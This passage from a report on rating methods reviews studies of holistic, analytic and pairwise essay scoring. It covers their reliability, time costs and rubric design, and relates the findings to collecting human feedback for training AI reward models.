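Haswell and Elliot describe another ETS study, in which Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman collected five essays from each student and had five readers score each essay on a three-level scale. Each reader made a crude judgement, but the sum of the five scores could take any of 11 values, from 5 to 15. In their 1966 report, the researchers concluded that quick holistic scoring was reliable and added information that objective tests missed. The study became one of the most influential on holistic scoring in the United States.

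Having each student write several essays also helps because people write better on some days and topics than on others, a source of error that no rubric can fix. In a 1951 study of Edinburgh schoolchildren, Douglas Finlayson estimated that, allowing for this variation, one essay marked by three people had a reliability of 0.79. A second essay would have raised it to 0.88.

### Scoring the same essays both ways

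Textbooks often describe analytic scoring as the more reliable method. *Examining Rubrics Used to Measure Writing Performance in U.S. Intensive English Programs* (Becker, 2011) cites four studies that support this claim. Experiments in Taiwan, Germany and Turkey are less favourable to analytic scoring.

The Taiwanese experiment has the cleanest design. In *Holistic Scoring Based on Analytic Features*, Liu gave 300 English essays from the national college entrance exam to 12 raters with at least five years' experience. Each rater scored 50 essays holistically, with one mark out of 20, and a different 50 analytically, with separate marks for content, organisation, grammar, vocabulary and mechanics (punctuation, capital letters and format) that added up to a total out of 20. Four different raters scored each essay, two holistically and two analytically. Half the raters began with holistic scoring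 and half with analytic scoring.

The two holistic scores correlated at 0.81 and the two analytic totals at 0.75. By a rough calculation, this gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in time was clearer, as raters averaged 54 minutes to give 50 essays one score each and 78 minutes to give five scores each, or about 65 and 94 seconds per essay.

When these figures replace the invented ones in the comparison of $r/(1-r)$ per minute, holistic scoring is about twice as efficient as analytic scoring. Because analytic scoring took 44% longer, its total would have needed a reliability of 0.86 to match holistic scoring's efficiency.

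The two methods also ranked the essays in nearly the same order. The average of the two holistic scores correlated at 0.91 with the average of the two analytic totals, which is about as high as the raters' inconsistency allows. If the exam is meant to produce one mark per candidate, the extra 24 minutes seem to have added little.

Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of Writing Ability in Secondary Education*, ran a larger comparison in Germany with 1,365 eighth-graders and seven writing tasks, such as answering a letter in the local newspaper that complained about young people's manners. The texts averaged 76 to 100 words, depending on the task. Seven raters gave each text an overall score on a five-level scale. In later rounds, with the texts reshuffled, they scored content, style and language correctness on separate four-level scales. A second group of seven raters answered 14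 yes-or-no questions about each text, on points such as grammar, paragraphing and whether the writer had included the main arguments.

For each task, two raters from the same group independently scored between 180 and 210 texts. The overall score had a median reliability of 0.69. The yes-or-no answers had a median kappa of only 0.46, but the total of all 14 had a reliability of 0.73.

*Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment* (Çetin, 2011) studied 31 young teachers of English in Turkey, most with little or no teaching experience and none with training in rating essays. Thirteen rated holistically, giving each essay a single score without a written rubric. The other 18 rated analytically, scoring eight features from 1 to 3 and adding up the scores. Pairs of holistic raters correlated at 0.78, more closely than pairs of analytic raters. The correlation was lowest, at 0.60, for pairs with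 one rater of each kind.

| Experiment | Raters | Reliability of one overall score | Reliability of the analytic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 12 experienced raters | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | 7 trained students per method | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Çetin | 31 untrained teachers | 0.78 | Between 0.60 and 0.78 |

All these figures are for a single rater's score. They suggest that the total from an analytic rubric is about as reliable as a holistic score.

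### Why studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which scores to compare. Holistic scoring looks far more reliable when the German overall score is compared with a typical yes-or-no answer (0.69 against 0.46), but analytic scoring looks slightly better when the answers are added up first. The sum is the fairer comparison when an exam needs one mark, while the individual answers matter when a teacher wants to tell a pupil what went wrong.

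Training can make holistic and analytic scoring more alike. The Taiwanese exam board teaches its raters the five analytic criteria and has them practise on sample essays before they give holistic scores. Liu's raters had the same training, so their holistic scores were quick summaries of criteria they already knew well. A rater who had never seen the criteria might have done worse.

Some older comparisons gave one method an unfair advantage. In 1950, Ann Coward at ETS had readers score 100 Foreign Service exams holistically and analytically. Holistic readers had to use every point on a ten-point scale, with most papers near the middle and no more than ten in either extreme category, while analytic readers had no such rules. Haswell and Elliot think the instructions may account for the correlations between the two methods. In an earlier British study by B. M. D. Cast, 12 teachers marked 40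 compositions by whichever method they normally used. Analytic marking was slightly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones, but the teachers who preferred it may have been more careful.

Agreement between raters can depend more on who they are and the conditions they work in than on whether they score holistically or analytically. Liu also looked up the marks that the same 300 essays had received in the real exam, where two readers scored each essay holistically. Those marks correlated at only 0.71, compared with 0.81 in the experiment. The essays and the marking scale were the same, so the difference must come from the raters or their working conditions, and it is larger than the difference between holistic and analytic scoring. Liu had chosen experienced raters for the experiment, and each marked only 100 essays.

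### What the extra scores add

An analytic rubric could still be worth the time if the separate scores contain information that is lost in a total. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, tested this on 930 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people applying to universities abroad. Half the essays answered a question about school subjects and half one about children's sport. Trained raters scored development (how fully the writer supports the ideas), organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. Two raters gave each score, and their averaged scores had reliabilities between 0.81 and 0.91.

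The raters could score each quality consistently, but the six scores largely rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.89. They also rose with essay length, as did the holistic scores from the original exam. Word count correlated with the holistic scores at about 0.9, so it could account for roughly 80% of their variation.

Lee and colleagues then calculated how strongly the scores would correlate among essays of the same length. The table gives some of the results, with one figure for each essay question.

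| Pair of scores | Who gave them | Correlation | Correlation with length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | Same raters | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.39 and 0.25 |
| Development and vocabulary | Mostly different raters | 0.85 and 0.82 | 0.35 and 0.25 |
| Development and mechanics | Mostly different raters | 0.66 and 0.73 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | Same raters | 0.88 and 0.89 | 0.67 and 0.69 |

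With essay length held constant, the correlation between every pair of scores except sentence variety and grammar fell to 0.50 or below. Raters may reward length whatever trait they are scoring. Or people with better English may write more in half an hour, in which case holding length constant removes real differences in skill. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample also included extra essays from both ends of the scale, which makes the correlations higher than they would be among ordinary candidates.

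### Testing for the halo effect

The halo effect could also make the scores rise and fall together, because a rater's overall impression would influence all of them. Nine of Liu's 12 raters said they had formed an overall impression before entering the separate scores.

The TOEFL study can help test whether the halo effect explains most of the correlation, because one group of raters scored development and organisation for most essays and another group scored the other four qualities. If it did, scores from the same person should be much more alike than scores from different people. But development correlated as strongly with vocabulary, usually scored by someone else, as with organisation, scored by the same rater. With essay length held constant, scores from the same group were somewhat closer on average. This could be because of a halo effect or because vocabulary, sentences and grammar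 are related skills.

Rating errors provide a second check for a halo effect. If one rater likes an essay more than the other does, and is therefore too generous about both its vocabulary and its sentences, the errors in those two scores will be correlated. In Lee and colleagues' variance estimates, the errors for sentence variety and grammar correlate at about 0.4. For every other pair of qualities, the correlation is within about 0.1 of zero. This check assumes that the researchers matched each rater's scores across qualities, and it can't detect a halo that affects both raters equally.

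The German raters scored content and style in separate rounds, with the texts in a new order, so they could not simply copy one score to the other. After correction for rater error, the two scores still correlated at between 0.79 and 0.95 on the four tasks that Schipolowski and Böhme analysed. Content and language correctness correlated less strongly, at about 0.62 to 0.65. Pupils with more to say may also tend to organise and phrase it better, which seems a more likely explanation for the overlap between content and style than raters remembering their first impression of hundreds of texts.

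Stephen Humphry and Sandra Heldsinger, two Australian assessment researchers, blame the halo effect partly on the layout of rubrics. Many rubrics are grids with the same number of levels for every quality. A rater who thinks of an essay as "a 4" can go down the column and enter 4 each time, without asking whether the grammar deserves it. If vocabulary had four levels and paragraphing had two, the rater would have to judge each one separately.

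The argument is plausible, but unequal scales are not enough to keep scores distinct. Liu's rubric had a maximum of 5 for content and organisation, 4 for grammar and vocabulary, and 2 for mechanics. Content, organisation, grammar and vocabulary still correlated with the total at between 0.89 and 0.97, though these figures are inflated because the total includes each score. Mechanics was lower, at 0.83 and 0.85. Its shorter scale may not be the reason, because mechanics also stood out in the TOEFL study, where it had the same five levels as vocabulary and grammar. A proper test would have raters score the same essays using versions of one rubric with equal and unequal scales.

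### When separate scores are useful

Most TOEFL candidates scored about equally well or badly on every part of the rubric. Lee and colleagues found clearly uneven scores for 13% of the writers on one question and 11% on the other. Several of these writers had good ideas and vocabulary but poor mechanics, a contrast that may be the most useful thing for a language learner to know.

Separate scores can also improve predictions. *Linear Models of Writing Assessments* (1984), an ETS memorandum, compared several statistical models of essay quality against students' school English grades and the students' ratings of their own writing. The most valid models used separate ratings of an essay's overall argument and structure, its sentences and its word choice. In *Alternative approaches to scoring* (1998), a study of science tasks, Waltman, Kahn and Koency found that raters overwhelmingly preferred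 the more analytic of two rubric formats for providing information to improve teaching.

Small details are often too unreliable to report. Raters agreed so poorly on the German yes-or-no question about vocabulary, on every task, that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. They found the broad scales for content, style and correctness more efficient than the 14 questions and essentially as informative. Because content and style were so hard to tell apart, two scores, one for substance and one for correctness, would probably preserve most of the information that a single score loses. In a chatbot rating task, the same approach would mean asking separately whether an answer is true and whether it is good, though these essay raters did not score factual accuracy.

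### Which features of a rubric keep scores reliable

Testing specialists recommend several ways to make quick scores reliable. The evidence is strongest for choosing a suitable number of score levels, mainly because very short scales make scores measurably less reliable.

The German yes-or-no questions illustrate this. Suppose that two raters' underlying judgements follow bell curves and correlate at $\rho$, and that each rater answers "yes" to the better half of the texts. The kappa between their answers is then

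$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.69, the reliability of the German overall score, kappa is 0.48. The median kappa for the yes-or-no questions was 0.46. So these raters may have judged the details about as consistently as whole texts, with lower agreement only because they had two answers to choose from. Adding up the 14 answers recovered the lost reliability, as adding up five readings did for the three-level scale of the 1960s.

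Adding levels beyond four or five brings less benefit, and a level that raters hardly ever use adds almost nothing. The German four-level scales had median reliabilities of 0.71 for content, 0.66 for correctness and 0.62 for style, compared with 0.69 for the five-level overall score. Schipolowski and Böhme had adapted the overall scale from a six-level American one and cut a level because very few texts would have received the lowest score.

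There is a good deal of evidence on rater training, but it conflicts. Paul Diederich wrote in 1946 that readers who marked four or five of the same papers and compared notes would agree more closely, though not completely. Schipolowski and Böhme, reviewing later studies, report that training had a fairly small effect on reliability in some and a larger one in others. Their own raters had about 80 hours of training for each scoring method and reached a reliability of 0.69, while Çetin's untrained teachers reached 0.78. The essays were different, so this doesn't show that training is useless. Çetin's teachers were also close in age and had all studied English teaching, so they may have shared a standard before they began. By contrast, the readers whose scores correlated at 0.31 in 1961 came from six different fields.

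Programmes with thorough training report high agreement, but they often define agreement generously. The National Writing Project, an American network for writing teachers, trains its scorers with sample papers and practice rounds. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, reports agreement of 89% to 93% on the network's six-point scales, counting scores within one point of each other as agreement. The German raters agreed on 97% of overall scores by the same definition, but gave exactly the same score only 57% of the time.

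Training can also produce agreement without improving judgement. Rexford Brown, a director at the National Assessment of Educational Progress, complained that ETS brought together very different people and taught them to recognise certain papers as 3s or 6s ("don't ask why, just internalize the training").

The evidence for providing sample essays at each level is weaker, although nearly every large programme uses them. A description such as "good organisation" means little until a rater has seen an essay that qualifies. A sample also gives the rater something to compare with, as in pairwise marking. In Taiwan, senior examiners pick samples from a pool of 1,500 exam essays and use ten of them to train raters. But programmes usually introduce sample essays together with training and a scoring guide, so their results don't show what the samples contribute. In the German study, raters with sample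 essays scored content more reliably (0.71) than raters with yes-or-no questions, even when the latter group's answers were added up (0.60). The two groups also used different scales, so the samples may not explain the difference.

Plus and minus marks let a rater record a strong 4 as 4+ without adding descriptions to the rubric. The argument for them is mostly mathematical. If scores have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.70, rounding to whole points accounts for about a twelfth of their variance. Plus and minus marks divide each point into thirds and remove most of that error, which would raise the reliability to about 0.76, provided that raters can judge such small differences. Averaging whole-point scores from two raters would raise it from 0.70 to 0.82.

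Exams that already use two raters get some of the same benefit without asking for finer judgements. ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* (2004) explains that these exams typically average two scores that are one point apart. If an essay lies between a 4 and a 5, one rater may choose 4 and the other 5, and the essay gets 4.5.

Task-specific criteria have the weakest support. They specify what a good answer to one question should contain, which ought to leave raters less room for disagreement. In the German study, raters used new content questions for each task but the same language questions throughout. The median kappa was 0.46 for the content questions and 0.44 for the language questions, which is practically no difference. But content may be harder to judge than language, so specific criteria could still have helped.

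Scoring guides also take a long time to develop. Becker quotes an estimate from 1977 that a guide for one writing task takes 60 to 80 hours. In that time, a rater working at the speed of Liu's raters could give a single score to between 3,300 and 4,400 essays. A national exam can use one guide for many thousands of candidates who all answer the same question, but AI developers usually want judgements on thousands of different questions, with only a few answers to each.

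## Experiments on essay marking by pairwise comparison

Essay raters can also compare essays instead of giving marks. In comparative judgement, they repeatedly pick the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Raters of chatbot answers do much the same job. Exam researchers have compared how long this method and ordinary marking take, and how well each predicts students' other results.

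### From choices to a scale

Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps.

1. The organiser collects the essays, removes the names and gives raters a short criterion, such as "the better writing".
2. Software picks the pairs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of $n$ essays, which makes 4,950 for 100 essays and nearly half a million for 1,000, so raters see only a small share of them. Jones and Davies advise picking pairs at random, while giving every essay the same number of comparisons. Adaptive software uses the results so far to choose the next pair.
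3. Several raters divide the comparisons among themselves, usually with no training.
4. A computer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. It starts with rough scores based on wins and losses, then adjusts them until the number of wins the model expects for each essay matches the number it really had.

Suppose raters compare each pair of three essays four times. The best essay wins three of its four comparisons with each of the others, and the middle essay wins three of four against the weakest, so the essays have 6, 4 and 2 wins. The fitted scores are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. With these scores, the best essay should beat the middle one 68% of the time and the weakest 82%, or six wins in eight comparisons.

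Most reward models use the same formula as comparative judgement, but they calculate each score from the text. In comparative judgement, the computer estimates a separate score for each essay without using its text.

The fitted scores come with standard errors, which shrink as an essay takes part in more comparisons:

$$SE_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

The sum runs over all of the essay's comparisons, and $p$ is its chance of winning each one. Researchers then summarise the whole scale with a figure called scale separation reliability (SSR), the share of the variation in scores that is left after subtracting the error:

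$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the scores and $MSE$ is the average squared standard error. In the example, the variance is 0.38 and the average squared error is 0.65, so SSR is about −0.7. A negative value means there are far too few comparisons to tell the essays apart. Ten times as many comparisons with the same proportion of wins would leave the scores unchanged, cut the average squared error to 0.065 and raise SSR to 0.83.

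### Comparisons against ordinary marking

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested three ways of marking essays at Cambridge University Press & Assessment. They used 450 handwritten essays from the 2019 GCSE English Language exam, which students in England usually sit at 16. In the real exam, one examiner had marked each essay out of 40, with up to 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy.

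The researchers divided the essays into three sets of 150 with the same spread of marks and used a different set for each method, so that examiners wouldn't speed up by recognising essays. Fifteen examiners who normally marked this exam took part.

- In pairwise comparison, examiners chose the better of two essays. Each essay appeared in 20 pairs.
- In rank ordering, they put packs of ten essays in order from best to worst. Each essay appeared in eight packs.
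- In levels-only marking, which Walland and Benton devised, ten of the examiners used the normal level descriptions but did not decide on a mark within the level. An essay got 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for accuracy, so its total was out of ten. Five examiners marked each essay.

Walland and Benton judged the results by their reliability and by what they call predictive value, the correlation between an essay's score and the mark the same student got for a similar essay in another paper of the exam. Even perfectly accurate scores for the first essay would give a correlation well below 1, because students do better on some days than others and only one examiner marked each second essay.

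The researchers also dropped judgements at random and recalculated the scores to see how each method would have done with less examiner time. They removed one inconsistent examiner's choices from the pairwise and ranking data, so the maximum numbers in the table are not whole.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
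| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering | 3 packs | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 packs | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

A single levels-only mark predicted performance on the other essay about as well as the full mark out of 40 had for the same students (0.62 against 0.63), and it took 3.1 minutes instead of 8.9. The finer marks within each level, which examiners find difficult and slow to decide, therefore seem to have added almost nothing. Three levels-only marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted significantly better.

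Pairwise comparison used examiners' time less efficiently than levels-only marking. Examiners needed only 3.65 minutes to read two essays and choose between them, but a choice gives much less information about an essay than a score out of ten. Matching the predictive value of three levels-only marks took ten comparisons per essay and almost twice as many hours. In the time needed for ordinary marking, examiners could have made about five comparisons per essay, which would have predicted about as well as the ordinary marks. Levels-only marking was nearly three times as efficient as pairwise comparison on the measure from the worked budget, $r/(1-r)$ per minute. That ratio is rough because Walland and Benton had to calculate reliability differently for the two methods.

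The reliability of 0.38 for four comparisons probably understates how good sparse comparisons are. Predictive value should fall with the square root of reliability, but it fell only from 0.74 to 0.61, which would correspond to a reliability of about 0.59.

A rater's strictness doesn't affect comparisons, but these examiners differed little in strictness. Differences between essays accounted for 63% of the variation in single levels-only scores, and differences in examiners' strictness accounted for only 3%. The other 34% was disagreement about particular essays, which comparisons don't prevent.

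Rank ordering had the highest reliability and the lowest predictive value. This may be partly due to chance in which essays were used, since the ordinary marks also predicted slightly less well in this set (0.60), and the differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant. Another possible reason is that the reliability figure overstates how certain the scores are. An examiner who misjudges one essay in a pack misplaces it against several others at once, but the model treats the steps of a ranking as separate choices.

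Ranking didn't save reading time either. Ranking a pack of ten essays took 30.6 minutes, or 3.1 minutes per essay. That was the same as a levels-only mark and more than the 1.8 minutes per essay in a pair. Ranking did produce many more comparisons, since a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, or one for every 41 seconds of work.

The least reliable figure in the study is the time for ordinary marking. Walland and Benton estimated it from 5,431 papers in the real exam, by comparing the time examiners spent on papers with the essay and on papers where the student had left it blank. The times for the new methods came from an experiment with a flat fee, less time pressure and no student's grade at stake, so examiners may have worked faster. If ordinary marking had taken six minutes under those conditions, examiners could have given two levels-only marks in the same time instead of three, and the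 improvement from two was not quite significant. The comparison between levels-only and pairwise marking is more reliable, because examiners did both in the same setting.

Walland and Benton measured time, not money, and left out training and supervision. Comparative judgement may need less of both, and it doesn't need a detailed mark scheme. This could matter more to a school marking one class's essays than to an exam board that already has trained examiners and a mark scheme.

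### Where the advantage of comparisons comes from

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, attributed the good results of comparative judgement to collecting many judgements of each essay and combining them with a statistical model. Supporters of the method often say instead that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one by itself. Ordinary marks could also be collected several times per essay and combined with a model, but exam boards usually have one person mark each essay and report that mark as it stands.

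Benton and Gallacher had unusually good data for testing this, because earlier studies had collected several kinds of judgement on the same 150 GCSE essays, each about 500 words long. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, 16 others had compared essays in random pairs, and another 18 had compared pairs chosen by adaptive software. Benton and Gallacher checked how well each set of scores correlated with the students' school-based English Language work and with their results in English Literature.

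They also scaled each examiner's marks by subtracting the examiner's average and dividing by the spread. This makes marks from strict and generous examiners comparable.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language work | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
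| Two marks, scaled | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Marks turned into comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of all marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Pairwise comparisons predicted better than a single raw mark per essay. But scaling the marks removed all the advantage of the adaptive pairs and between a third and a half of that of the random pairs. The random comparisons took slightly longer than three marks per essay would have, but predicted about as well as two.

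The most direct test turned marks into comparisons. For every pair in the random study, Benton and Gallacher took the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random, then fitted the same kind of model as for the real comparisons. If seeing two essays side by side improved people's judgement, the real comparisons should have predicted better than the ones derived from marks. They predicted slightly better for Language and slightly worse for Literature.

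In Shah and colleagues' experiment on distances between cities, comparing worked far better than estimating, probably because most people have no reliable sense of how far 900 miles is. Examiners share a mark scheme and have practice using it, which may explain why the result here seems to conflict with that one.

Benton and Gallacher's examiners spent about 1.75 minutes on each essay in a pair and seven minutes on each mark, yet their choices were as useful as choices derived from the marks. In Benton and Gallacher's table, the average of the 17 marks had correlations of 0.66 and 0.74, but these fell to 0.56 and 0.65 when the researchers reduced the marks to wins and losses, keeping only the winner of each pair. The win-loss calculation used marks from about 13 examiners per essay instead of 17, but four extra examiners would make little difference to an average of that size.

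The study has some weaknesses. The marking times are estimates from a questionnaire that asked examiners how long they usually took to mark two questions. Each correlation covers only 121 to 128 students, so small differences between correlations may be due to chance. The examiners who compared essays had also marked this exam paper before, while the 17 who gave marks had not. This difference in experience should have favoured the comparisons. It may also explain why scaling improved the marks so much, since examiners who are new to a paper may differ more in how strictly they mark it.

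Pairwise comparison did not reward essay length any more than marking did. Very short essays scored badly with both methods, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. So these examiners were not simply picking the longer essay to finish sooner.

Ian Jones replied by removing the statistical model from comparative judgement instead of adding one to marking. His *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons in place of the modelled ones. The raw scores were less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases, so the model can't be the main reason that comparative judgement usually works. This makes sense with random pairs, because each essay is compared with a mixture of strong and weak essays, so its number of wins is already a fair score. The model matters more when some essays happen to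 be compared with stronger essays than others are.

Jones's result does not bear on the other half of Benton and Gallacher's explanation, the number of judgements. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) also question the usual appeal to psychology, which they say the literature treats superficially.

### How many comparisons an essay needs

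Published recommendations range from 10 to 41 comparisons per essay, partly because people count comparisons differently. Each comparison involves two essays, so 1,000 comparisons of 100 essays can be reported as 10 per essay, dividing the total by the number of essays, or as 20, counting the pairs each essay appears in. The table uses the second count, and its hours assume the 3.65 minutes per pair that Walland and Benton measured.

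| Source | Pairs per essay | Aim | Hours for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 analysis of 49 assessments | 10 to 14 | SSR of 0.70 | 304 to 426 |
| 2019 analysis of 49 assessments | 26 to 37 | SSR of 0.90 | 791 to 1,125 |
| 2022 simulation | 41 | An accurate estimate of reliability | 1,247 |
| 2025 analysis of 101 datasets | 20 | SSR of 0.80 | 608 |

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) make the most recent recommendation in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, which also summarises the 2019 analysis. They advise collecting ten comparisons per essay, which puts each essay in 20 pairs. This falls between the two 2019 figures, as does their target reliability, so the two analyses largely agree.

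They chose 0.80 because the usual threshold of 0.70 was too easy to meet. To check SSR, they split the raters in each dataset into two random groups, fitted a scale for each group and correlated the two scales. They repeated this 100 times per dataset and took the median correlation. SSR was above 0.70 in 95% of the datasets, but the median correlation was above 0.70 in only 67%.

The check slightly understates the method's reliability, because each group has only half the comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues therefore also calculated SSR from half the data, using only datasets without adaptive pairing. The two groups' scores correlated above 0.70 in 32 of the 35 datasets where this SSR was above 0.80.

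The recommendation of 41 comparisons per item is about when SSR can be trusted, which may be well after the scores themselves are reliable enough. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) simulated comparisons between items whose true scores they knew. They counted how many comparisons it took before SSR was, in 95% of simulations, no higher than the true reliability and at most 0.10 below it. They based their recommendation on the hardest case, a set of only 20 items that were close in quality. A margin of 0.05 would have required 72 comparisons per item.

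More comparisons do not always lead to high reliability. Three of the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues analysed came from taste tests of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza. Their scale separation reliability (SSR) was below 0.80 even though each product was in more than 100 comparisons. People have different tastes, so no single scale could predict their choices very well. Ratings of a chatbot's tone or level of detail could have the same problem.

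### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive software is meant to save raters' time by pairing essays with similar scores, since close comparisons are the most informative and should produce a reliable scale sooner. But early scores depend mostly on luck. An essay that happens to win its first few comparisons is then paired with other early winners, and seldom with the weaker essays that could show whether it was really better than them. Differences due to early luck can therefore persist, spreading out the scores and raising SSR.

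In Benton and Gallacher's study of essays, the adaptive comparisons had an SSR of 0.97 and the random ones only 0.72, but the adaptive scores were worse at predicting the students' two other results. Kinnear and colleagues also found higher SSRs for adaptive sessions across studies, with an average of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for random sessions with a similar range of comparisons per item. They therefore left adaptive sessions out of the analysis behind their recommendation.

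### Time and effort for the rater

In *Judging texts with rubrics and comparative judgement*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned raters either to score 35 texts with a rubric or to compare the same texts in pairs. Both methods took about the same time to produce a stable ranking. The researchers didn't count the time it takes to write a rubric or set up the comparisons, and a stable ranking isn't necessarily a correct one. But random assignment makes it unlikely that one method had more careful raters, a problem with some of the older studies of holistic and analytic scoring.

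In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Improving self-reflection assessment practices*, raters compared students' written reflections on their own work. The raters liked not having to grade each reflection, but found the comparisons time-consuming, especially the first few.

Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, interviewed the 15 examiners from the Cambridge experiment, who had each judged 100 pairs and ranked eight packs of ten. Some worried about how little they were reading. One could often decide after the first paragraph or two and rarely finished an essay. This examiner later rechecked some of the decisions and reached the same conclusions. Another feared that examiners who worked quickly would miss details.

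Other examiners did not find comparisons quick. Before choosing, they read the essays several times or worked out marks using the official scheme or one of their own. The researchers had told them not to do this and had said that a "gut reaction" was fine, but after years of detailed marking, some examiners did not trust their instincts. One remained unsure even after deciding. A rater who marks both essays to compare them does the work of two ratings, but the organiser learns only which essay the rater chose.

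Some examiners enjoyed the freedom, and one called it "liberating" after the complicated mark scheme. Many liked that several people would judge each essay, so that no student's result depended on one person. But one examiner wondered whether anonymous, shared decisions might make people less careful. Raters in AI training often work under similar conditions, where nobody is likely to ask them about a particular rating.

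People in Walland and Benton's study worked at very different speeds on the same task. One examiner typically spent 38 seconds on a pair, while another spent almost six and a half minutes. For packs of ten, typical times ranged from under 6 minutes to 95 minutes.

In levels-only marking, the three slowest examiners agreed best with their colleagues. They typically took between 3.4 and 7.9 minutes per essay, and their scores correlated with the other examiners' totals at 0.85 or 0.86. The other seven typically took between 1.7 and 3 minutes, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.80. This fits the idea that rushing makes judgements worse, but the examiners chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been better examiners in other ways.

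The pattern was less clear for pairs. The two fastest examiners, who usually took less than a minute, fitted the group's scale better than average. The examiner whose choices the researchers discarded was the fourth slowest. Examiners may be able to choose between two very different essays after reading a paragraph, whereas to give a level for accuracy they have to look for errors throughout the essay.

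### One comparison per pair in AI training

AI developers usually spread their raters' time much more thinly, collecting only one comparison for each pair of answers, and an answer may not appear in any other pair. But some projects had a second person judge at least a sample of the same pairs, and Casper and colleagues collected the resulting agreement rates.

Comparative judgement could not score essays that each appeared in only one comparison. If an essay wins its only comparison, the Bradley-Terry estimate of its score rises without limit, because a higher score always makes that win more likely. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores every answer with the same calculation, so thousands of comparisons between other answers also affect each answer's score. Recommendations such as 20 pairs per essay therefore don't carry over directly to AI feedback.

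If Benton and Gallacher are right that comparisons work because there are so many of them, a reward model can benefit too, but only on qualities that recur across many comparisons. Its training data may include hundreds of pairs in which one answer is politer than the other, so random errors in judging politeness will largely cancel out. But if only one pair depends on whether 1900 was a leap year and the rater gets it wrong, no other comparison will correct the error.

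Levels-only marking may also be harder to copy than it looks, because the examiners who needed only three minutes per score had years of experience with the full mark scheme, and all the essays answered the same question. Raters who see a new topic every few minutes don't have such a standard to rely on.

Single comparisons also make it harder to find careless raters. Walland and Benton could identify their inconsistent examiner because other people had judged the same essays many times. When only one person sees each pair, a developer can instead check raters against pre-scored examples or the reward model's predictions. The predictions can mislead if the reward model has learned a shortcut that most raters share, because a rater who checks the facts will then look inconsistent.

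## Experiments on formats for human feedback to AI

Researchers have run fewer experiments on rating AI outputs than on marking essays, and several of the AI experiments had only a handful of raters. Some measured both how long a format took and how good the judgements were, but their results differ sharply on how much extra time detailed feedback takes.

### Detail that cost 9% and detail that cost 92%

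In *CQA-Eval*, six physicians rated 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients, such as what causes ringworm. Each question had one answer by doctors, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. The physicians judged whether an answer was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it explained the risks. In the coarse format, they rated the answer as a whole. In the fine format, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted one at a time, on the same three qualities. Three physicians rated each answer in both formats, at different points in the study.

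Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, and rating it by sentences took 460 seconds, or 92% more.

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages added only 9% to the time of a plain comparison. On average, raters marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them as dislikes, and ticked almost four reasons for each from a list of 39. The researchers had drawn up the list after three people explained their reactions in their own words. The questions were about news stories, Wikipedia pages, Yelp reviews and research papers.

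### Is reading the main cost?

CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference to careful reading and weighing. If reading alone took most of the time, detailed feedback would add relatively little time for long outputs and relatively more for short ones. Reading the medical answers once can explain only about an eighth of the time physicians spent on them, although their short length seems to fit this pattern. The answers averaged about 100 words, which most people can read in roughly half a minute, and the physicians spent four minutes on each even in the coarse format. The rest of the time must have gone on rereading, recalling the medicine, consulting the instructions and deciding.

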